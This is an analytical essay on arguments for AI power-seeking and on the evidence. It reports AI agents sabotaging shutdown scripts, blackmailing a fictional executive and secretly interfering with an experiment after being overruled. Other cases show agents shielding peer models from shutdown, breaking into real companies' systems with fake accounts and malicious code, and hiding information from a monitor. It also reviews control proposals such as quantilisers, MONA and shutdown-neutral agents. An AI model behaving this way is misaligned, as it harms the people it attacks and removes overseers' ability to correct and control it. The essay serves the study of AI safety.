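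Thorstad is more convincing when he asks why shuffled goals should tell us anything about a particular machine. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values among the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. But people don't acquire their values by anything like a shuffle, so this doesn't show that Thorstad was lucky to turn out law-abiding.

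Training doesn't choose a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

### The harmless alternative to shutdown

Thorstad also argues that the same counting would support implausible conclusions. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states, but it can never leave Dreamland.

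Suppose the robot at the fork has nine Dreamland states in place of shutdown. It now has twelve possible end states, nine of them harmless. With independent random rewards, a Dreamland state is best nine times in twelve, whereas shutdown was best one time in four. If the counting argument is sound, we have made the robot much safer just by adding more harmless end states.

If defenders of the theorem accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If they reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, their argument depends on which differences the agent cares about rather than on the number of states. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply, and it looks right. If all nine states always have the same reward, Dreamland is best only one time in four, as shutdown was.

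But the reply applies to the other side of the fork too. For a robot that cares only about coffee, two of the three rooms may always have the same reward. Shutdown is then best one time in three instead of one in four. So we can't count an agent's options until we know something about its goal.

A defender can save a version of the argument by considering only goals about the world outside the machine. Most of these goals depend on things like the number of cups of coffee or paperclips, and none depends on how many sheep the machine has counted. Rewards then vary across outcomes in the outside world but are the same throughout Dreamland, so most such goals give the machine a reason to stay out of Dreamland. It is fair to assume that commercial systems will have goals of this kind, since companies build them to get things done in the world. But the original argument was supposed to work without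 any assumption about machines' goals.

### Which means are convergent?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, first drafted as *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow looked for tendencies that even an agent with randomly picked desires would have. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He didn't find a similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

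Biases of this kind can be quite small. Suppose an agent can choose A, choose B, or toss a coin to get C or D, and it values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best about 29% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the agent had no bias against chance. This is because an average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value is.

An agent that wants to keep its options open also need not want to get rid of people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. This matters to an agent that gains from trade or from other people's ideas, but not much to one that can do everything better itself. Gallow also distinguishes keeping an option available from making it as likely as possible to stay available. For example, a robot might leave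 a door unlocked without posting a guard to stop anyone from locking it.

Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about whether power is a convergent goal, but a lot depends on the definition of power. Gallow warns that we could define power so that it is useful by definition, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney concedes that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, but replies that we can still learn something from them about the risks an agent would run to gain power.

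Even goal preservation, which Gallow counts as a real bias, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that a rational agent need not try to keep its goals. Suppose the coffee robot drops its goal at noon. Until noon it does everything it can to fetch coffee, and after noon it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time.

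This may well be right about what rationality requires, but it offers little reassurance about a machine that plans. Before an engineer reprograms the robot, it can compare a future in which that happens with one in which it doesn't. If the robot scores futures by how much coffee they contain, the future without the reprogramming scores higher, and the robot will choose it whether or not rationality requires that choice.

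In an October forum essay, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used the term so vaguely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo adds that confident theories formed before there was any evidence have a very poor record, and that predictions of an AI takeover still rely heavily on this one. Arepo also worries that the idea may even do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

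"Incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney's definitions are clear and do imply things about how agents will choose. We also use the idea sensibly in other cases. LessWrong's wiki entry on *instrumental convergence* describes finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that a technologically advanced civilisation had built it before we knew what it was for, because such cables would be useful for so many purposes.

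Arepo's objection about prediction is stronger, and Tarsney's own proof supports it. To predict what a given machine will do, we need to know its goal, how far ahead it plans and what it can do in its surroundings.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) makes these conditions part of what an instrumental goal is. In Fourie's account, a means such as staying switched on becomes necessary only when people have imposed an end on the system, its planning horizon is long enough and it operates in a particular environment. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies rather than hope to eliminate them. But if a tendency depends on a long horizon, a designer may be able to remove it by shortening the horizon, at least in products that don't need to plan far ahead.

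### What the power would cost

Premise 2 holds in a narrower form than usually stated. Options are useful to a machine that plans far ahead and has a goal in the outside world, and near-absolute power would be useful to almost any such machine. Whether smaller amounts of power are useful depends on the goal and on what the machine has to give up to get them.

The theorems do much less for premise 3, which says that machines will take these means even at great cost to people. A machine may find power useful and still leave it alone, because it expects to do well without it, because the attempt would probably fail, or because it cares about the people in the way. Put all this on a scale where 1 is everything the machine wants and 0 is nothing. Let c be what it expects from cooperating, p the probability that seizing power would succeed and give it everything, and k the value it puts on the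 harm it would do by trying. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, it should try when

p − k > c

A machine that expects 0.9 from cooperating and doesn't care about people should try to take power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it also subtracts 0.3 for the harm to people, no chance of success is high enough. But if it expects only 0.2 from cooperating, it should try whenever its chance is above 50%, even with the same concern for people. So a machine with only moderate scruples may cooperate while people give it most of what it wants, but try to take power once they stop.

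Russell's coffee robot shows the same thing. Pressing the button always works, so p is 1, and c is the robot's chance of fetching the coffee without pressing it. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off, c is 0.99, and the robot leaves the button alone even if it counts the harm at only 0.02. This supports LeCun's view that a safeguard in the objective could prevent the behaviour. But if the human is walking towards the switch and will almost certainly reach it, c falls to perhaps 0.05, and the robot leaves the button alone only if it counts the harm at more than 0.95. A safeguard that works when shutdown is unlikely may therefore fail when someone tries to stop the machine.

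All of this assumes that the machine estimates its chances correctly. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can leave models with a tendency to seek power for its own sake. A model might learn this from the characters it imitates or from reinforcement learning. It could also be very good at a well-defined task like hacking but very bad at judging whether the hacking serves any larger plan. It might then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no real chance of success. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the risk from machines that seek power rationally, because a machine can do serious damage while trying to take over the world even if it isn't capable of succeeding.

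## What do today's AI agents do when something stands between them and their goal?

If the argument for danger is right, a capable agent with a goal should look for a way past a person or rule that stands in its way. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by deliberately putting AI agents in that position. In 2026, several agents ended up there by accident and broke into the computers of real companies.

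An agent might work around an obstacle to finish the job someone gave it, resist being shut down, or gather money and influence to use later for something else. Omohundro's chess robot does all of these, but a real system could easily do one without the others. Gathering influence for later use is the most worrying, because it could continue after the job is done.

### Disabling the off switch

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Several of the best models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5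 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script and carried on.

The strictest instructions required the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and to put this above everything else. Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance to shutdown, but Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. In its written reasoning, the model focused on completing what it treated as its main task. When the researchers made clear that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting altogether.

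This explanation fits Gemini well but Grok 4 badly. Another result from Schlatter and colleagues suggests that confusion was part of the problem. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A drive to survive would not, alone, give a model an obvious reason to respond differently depending on where the instruction was.

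But the DeepMind explanation doesn't make the result harmless. Gemini got rid of the shutdown script because being off would have left the job unfinished, which is the same reason Russell's coffee robot presses its button. So the tests support premise 2, that survival is useful for most goals, and show that some models act on it when that is easy.

These results provide little evidence about premise 3, that machines will take such means even at great cost to people, because no one is harmed when a model answers a few extra maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that they would resist it when doing so would lead to existential catastrophe. It also points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

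### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment" tested whether models would hurt someone. In the best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's researchers attributed the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time they knew of no such case outside a test.

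The usual criticism is that the scenario gave the model almost nothing else to do. The secret, the threat and the deadline arrived together, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. The 96% figure is therefore no use as an estimate of how often an agent in real use would blackmail anybody. The lack of options matters less if we want to know whether the model's values would restrain it, since the model could always have accepted being replaced. The tests therefore bear on premise 4, that a machine's goals won't contain what would restrain it. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 to avoid harming people, and in this scenario the training usually failed.

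Developers can train this behaviour away, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI lab. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted what it can post.

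Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly, while presenting the work as normal. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in their combined 200 runs, but many interfered openly, in as many as 13 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.6.

The model could have refused to take part, so the objection that it had no other choice doesn't apply here. There are other reasons for caution. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tuned them against particular models, so a model's low failure rate may only mean that they didn't find the right scenario for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

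Gemini's sabotage also fits the chess robot story poorly, because it did nothing for the job the lab had assigned. It served something like a moral view, which the scenario had partly supplied by giving the model a history of objections. A machine that puts its own ethics above its instructions can also take control away from people, though those who worry about premise 4 usually imagine a machine with no ethics.

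A 2026 study from the University of California also found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with before. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with work at Google DeepMind, where scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing how much the goal mattered. The California researchers said their prompts contained no such language.

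### Breaking into real companies

Readers can always suspect that a model in a staged test is acting out the scenario. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

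Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) describes incidents that happened during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it connected. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in these tests.

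Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to get a harmful program into a public software library so that the exercise's target would install it. It needed a phone number to open an account, so it looked for money to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used access it gained from one of them to enter a real company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and hardly ever questioned that assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

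Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model searched about 9,000 possible targets before it broke into one. It stopped when it identified its target as real. In most of Anthropic's replays it continued, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

Meta and Google reported similar incidents. Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 was involved in a misconfigured security test run by another company, and Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

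These incidents are strong evidence that agents will work around obstacles to finish an assigned task, even when this does some harm to strangers. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, the sort of persistence MIRI expected from systems that can do long tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. There is also no sign that the models resisted giving up their tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

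The incidents support premise 3 less strongly than they might seem. Someone had told these models to break into computers without saying which ones were off limits, so the harm was very close to what they had been asked to do.

Some milder cases are closer to everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on someone else's server, and getting around fees and other restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

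### Telling the model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a security test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

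The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that all this was "entirely unsurprising" given the test conditions. UK AISI told Cyber Daily that it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to forbid this sort of conduct. The set-up made such conduct more likely, but most people who found that an exercise had no solution would report it rather than deceive a stranger.

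Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" during the run, so it may have mistakenly believed they were not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of its work that the model had written just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 facts which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another system imitating the internet.

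With about four of these facts, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked. Even with all 16 facts, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "do not attack", it continued in only three of 25.

Anthropic's replays of the earlier break-in gave partly similar results. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that it might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88% at one point, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before. One blunt line saying that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from taking that step, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic's line came right before the model's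 next step, while UK AISI's facts were part of a long summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model has failed at a security exercise and could attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
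| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is not very reassuring, because the model mostly held back when it expected the attack to be too difficult. This matters for premise 5, that dangerous systems will be able to succeed. A model that behaves well only because it can't carry out an attack may behave worse as it becomes more capable, and OpenAI's models did attack more often from one generation to the next. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

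### Five explanations

People have offered at least five explanations for behaviour like this: the model is pursuing a goal, it is imitating stories about rogue AI, its instructions were unclear, it thinks the setting is simulated, or training has rewarded it for persisting. These explanations overlap, and the right combination probably varies from case to case.

Unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour. Clarifying them was enough to stop Gemini from resisting in the shutdown test, and hints about authorisation had a large effect on Opus 4.7. But unclear instructions don't explain why Grok 4 resisted more under the clearest instruction, or why Mythos 5 attacked in three replays despite a section that prohibited this.

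Imitation is the most plausible explanation where the scenario resembles fiction. A threatened AI that discovers an affair is a thriller plot, and the phrase "allow yourself to be shut down" mostly appears in stories about machines that refuse. Models' protection of other models also suggests imitation, because keeping another model running doesn't necessarily help a model with its own task. Fortune reports that the researchers in California suggested the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others. Imitation explains the break-ins less well, because Mythos 5 spent hundreds of tedious steps trying to register accounts. Even when a model is only imitating a villain, it can cause the same harm if it does so well enough.

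The belief that the setting was simulated looks more like an excuse than a cause. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the break-in on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional. One was that the exercise had to have a solution, so the person standing in the way must be part of it. They found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Still, the belief made some difference, since the blunt line about the public internet stopped the model.

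Goal pursuit predicts much of what Mythos 5 did, including the search for money, the fake accounts and the bad arguments, all of which could have helped it get the hidden data. But if a system has a steady goal, reminders of its limits shouldn't lose their effect within minutes. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's reminder of which systems were in bounds came immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the step.

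Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and UK AISI's results seem to show it too. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never began an attack in the 100 new scenarios. But when they were placed partway through Mythos 5's attack, all three often continued it, even in situations where they would say, if asked, that it would harm real people. These results fit a habit of continuing whatever is already under way better than they fit a goal that the model weighs against the harm at each step.

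It is less clear where such a habit would come from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. That would fit the evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader, but the researchers had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic was able to examine its own reinforcement learning runs and found biased reasoning in them, but the bias didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic never identified a single root cause.

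### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's newest models behave much better than Mythos 5, the opposite of what we would expect if capability made goal-directed systems more ruthless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks updated training is responsible, while UK AISI is less sure. Anthropic found that adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. However, Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment was being tested in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. The newer Claude models considered this far more often, and may have behaved well because they knew what the researchers were looking for.

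A model therefore has a reason to go ahead if it believes its victims are fictional, but a reason to hold back if it believes its conduct is being examined. Researchers can't learn much from the fact that a model thought it was being tested unless they know which of these it believed.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. That rate is still far above the 1% and 0.3% that UK AISI measured.

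### Gathering influence for later

There is hardly any evidence of agents building up power for future use. Mythos 5 looked for money, but only to pay for a phone number, and it created fake accounts to get one piece of code accepted. Money and fake accounts could be useful for almost any goal, as Bostrom's thesis predicts, but nothing suggests that the model meant to keep them.

The closest case outside a test involved an agent built with OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad access to somebody's computer and accounts. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected the agent's contribution, and that the agent then published an article attacking the volunteer by name to force a change of mind. Nobody had staged the incident, and the agent was trying to gain influence over a person, but only over a single decision that had already gone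 against it.

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because these tests were badly suited to finding any. An agent in a 34-hour security exercise has no later use for whatever it collects. The blackmail scenario had a deadline the same afternoon, and Anthropic's researchers noted that it left out slower, preventive moves against people who might become a threat. Agents that run for months, such as the one that manages a small office shop in Anthropic's Project Vend, would be better to study. But such an agent has good business reasons to build up savings and useful contacts, so it would be hard to tell when it had started to collect them for some other purpose.

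## Can a system pursue goals and stay safe?

In a 2019 example that Thorstad quotes, Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The goal was noble, but it left out nearly everything else people care about.

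Thorstad replies that this might happen if people had to turn their wishes into a crude formula, but that a system that understands ordinary language can fill in the unstated limits, as GPT-4o did when it refused to consider the tumours. But Russell's machine could know that people would be horrified and go ahead because their horror counts for nothing in its choices. If asked, Mythos 5 would usually say that its attack on the software maintainer would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. Still, it is probably easier to train a system to respect a limit that it already understands.

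### How wrong does a goal have to be?

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in that a powerful optimiser lacking just one of them could create a future that people would find worthless. An optimiser without boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace thinks leaving out a value is the wrong sort of mistake to worry about. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators that learned from photographs hardly ever do. If AI systems learn values as well as they learned faces, their errors may be small, such as caring slightly too much about satisfaction compared with joy.

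People's values also differ from one another. Grace argues that if an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped needn't be worse than one shaped by other people. Even people with nasty values mostly behave tolerably, because it is in their interests. So a system's goals only have to be close enough to human values, though nobody knows how close that is.

A short calculation supports Grace if the errors are small everywhere. Suppose the value the system gives an outcome never differs from the true value by more than ε, and the system picks the outcome it rates highest. It may overrate that outcome by up to ε and underrate the best outcome by up to ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best.

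But errors can be tiny in almost every case and enormous in a few. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for minimising the number of tomato plants that looked unwatered. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The measure worked well as long as the agent could see the plants. Training on human ratings could create the same flaw on a larger scale, since people rate what they can observe. They would rate a safe factory the same as one that only looks safe because the system has tampered with the sensors.

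The comparison with faces has another weakness. An image generator produces a typical face, whereas a system looking for the best plan searches for an extreme. If you search for the image that a face detector scores highest, you don't get a face, because the search finds the detector's mistakes.

Suppose a system correctly scores a million plans between 0 and 100, except for one disastrous plan, which it scores at 1,000. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will always choose the disastrous one, which it would almost never do if it picked at random. So the harder a system searches, the more accurate its goal must be for it to be safe. Grace's comparison fits a language model that writes the sort of plan a sensible person would, but it is much less reassuring about a system that generates a million plans and carries out the highest-scoring one.

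### Choosing at random from the better options

One remedy is to make the system search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilisers". It gave the example of a maximiser that pursues profit on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the trades that human traders make, and the frequency of each. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to things people sometimes do.

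If people take an action with probability D, a quantiliser takes it with probability at most D/q. Adding this up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to list. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would crash the market, and these plans are also the most profitable. A maximiser would always choose one of them, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would do so one time in 1,000.

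*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a big heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the problem of where to get a trustworthy collection of ordinary actions. Records of human traders might work for trading, but no such records exist for things nobody has done yet. If the collection covers every possible action equally, it may contain many ways to seize power, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the decision rules it analyses. Training a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a commenter on Forethought's newsletter.

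The guarantee also weakens as tasks get harder. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the formula then allows a billion times the ordinary harm.

Long tasks cause similar trouble. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses each step separately, it can always take a step that people take a tenth of the time. People would take ten such steps in a row only once in ten billion attempts, but the quantiliser could take them every time. Choosing a whole plan at once would avoid this, but the designers would need a trustworthy collection of whole plans.

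### Training without a long-range reward

Limiting how far ahead a system looks is a different approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose senior author is Rohin Shah, change how training rewards each step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the reward it brings now plus the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

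MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", uses only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly sets up a later cheat.

One of the MONA experiments uses a simple grid world in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a block going in. Each block earns 1 point, and each move costs 0.01. Pushing in one block in 5 moves scores 0.95. Using one block to cover the camera and then pushing both in scores 1.85 if it takes 15 moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block.

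In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from its own rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without mentioning it, by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

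These results are good evidence that the method removes the incentive it targets, at least in tasks of this size. The language-model tasks had only two steps. The method's success also depends heavily on what the approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the cheating came back. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

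MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that just prints the answers to known tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, which seriously constrains an agent that works for a day between checks. MONA also can't easily teach a system to make brilliant moves that its overseers don't understand, like AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think today's risks don't justify the likely loss of performance.

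### A robot that leaves its off switch alone

Shortening a system's horizon doesn't give it a reason to welcome correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, look for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which is in effect an answer to Russell's coffee robot example.

A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It estimates that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. The person knows whether the plan is good.

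| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch working, because the person will use it only when the plan is bad. This depends on the person knowing whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting for the lightning would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

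The advantage vanishes when the robot is certain. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, acting and asking are both worth 10, and even a small chance of human error makes asking worse. In the original example, if the person makes the wrong choice one time in five, asking is worth 4 instead of 6. At two times in five it is worth 2, the same as acting. More generally, if the robot thinks its plan is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the person errs with probability e, then

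advantage of asking over acting = 10 × (1 − p − e)

So the robot asks the person only if it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is 95% sure that a terrible plan is good would ignore anyone it expected to be wrong more than 5% of the time.

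People may be more reliable when the stakes are high, which would help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows a plan worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 5, the person misjudges a plan worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth +20 or −20 only about 2% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. It proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

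However, Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a robot like this may stop deferring once it has learned enough to remove its uncertainty, and that it may want to learn in ways people would object to, such as scanning their brains. A deeper limitation is that the game starts with a robot that wants what is best for the person. Omohundro's chess robot is sure that winning is good, so it learns nothing useful about its goal when the engineer reaches for its plug.

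Thorstad uses the same idea against arguments that shutdown will be hard. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he describes his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A system that cares at all about people should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that something is going badly wrong. This seems right for a system with roughly decent goals, which is probably the easier case.

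### No preference about when to stop

A system would be safer if it left its shutdown button alone even when it was confident and its goals were bad. A theorem by Thornley shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose an agent's preferences meet some fairly standard conditions, and it cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows. The agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it expects to do better by continuing to run, and will press the button itself if it expects to do worse.

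Exact indifference between the two wouldn't last, because a slight improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. But Thornley also argues that an agent can have preferential gaps, like yours between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which remain when one option improves slightly. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. The agent would prefer collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two in an hour, but would have no preference between an hour's run and a day's.

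Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. It evaluates how well a plan would do if the run lasted an hour, a day or a week, and does not favour a plan for making the week-long run more likely. Disabling the switch therefore gains it nothing, and if doing so means giving up even one coin, the agent has a reason not to do it.

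Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it does best by varying them at random. They measure the result, which they call neutrality, as

neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to be nearly neutral while collecting almost as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The researchers have also tried the method on language models.

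Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent gets less done. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will have more money if they don't pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores that it could get more done by running longer. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 100, but a neutral agent averages 50.5. Both agents get full marks on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by useful.

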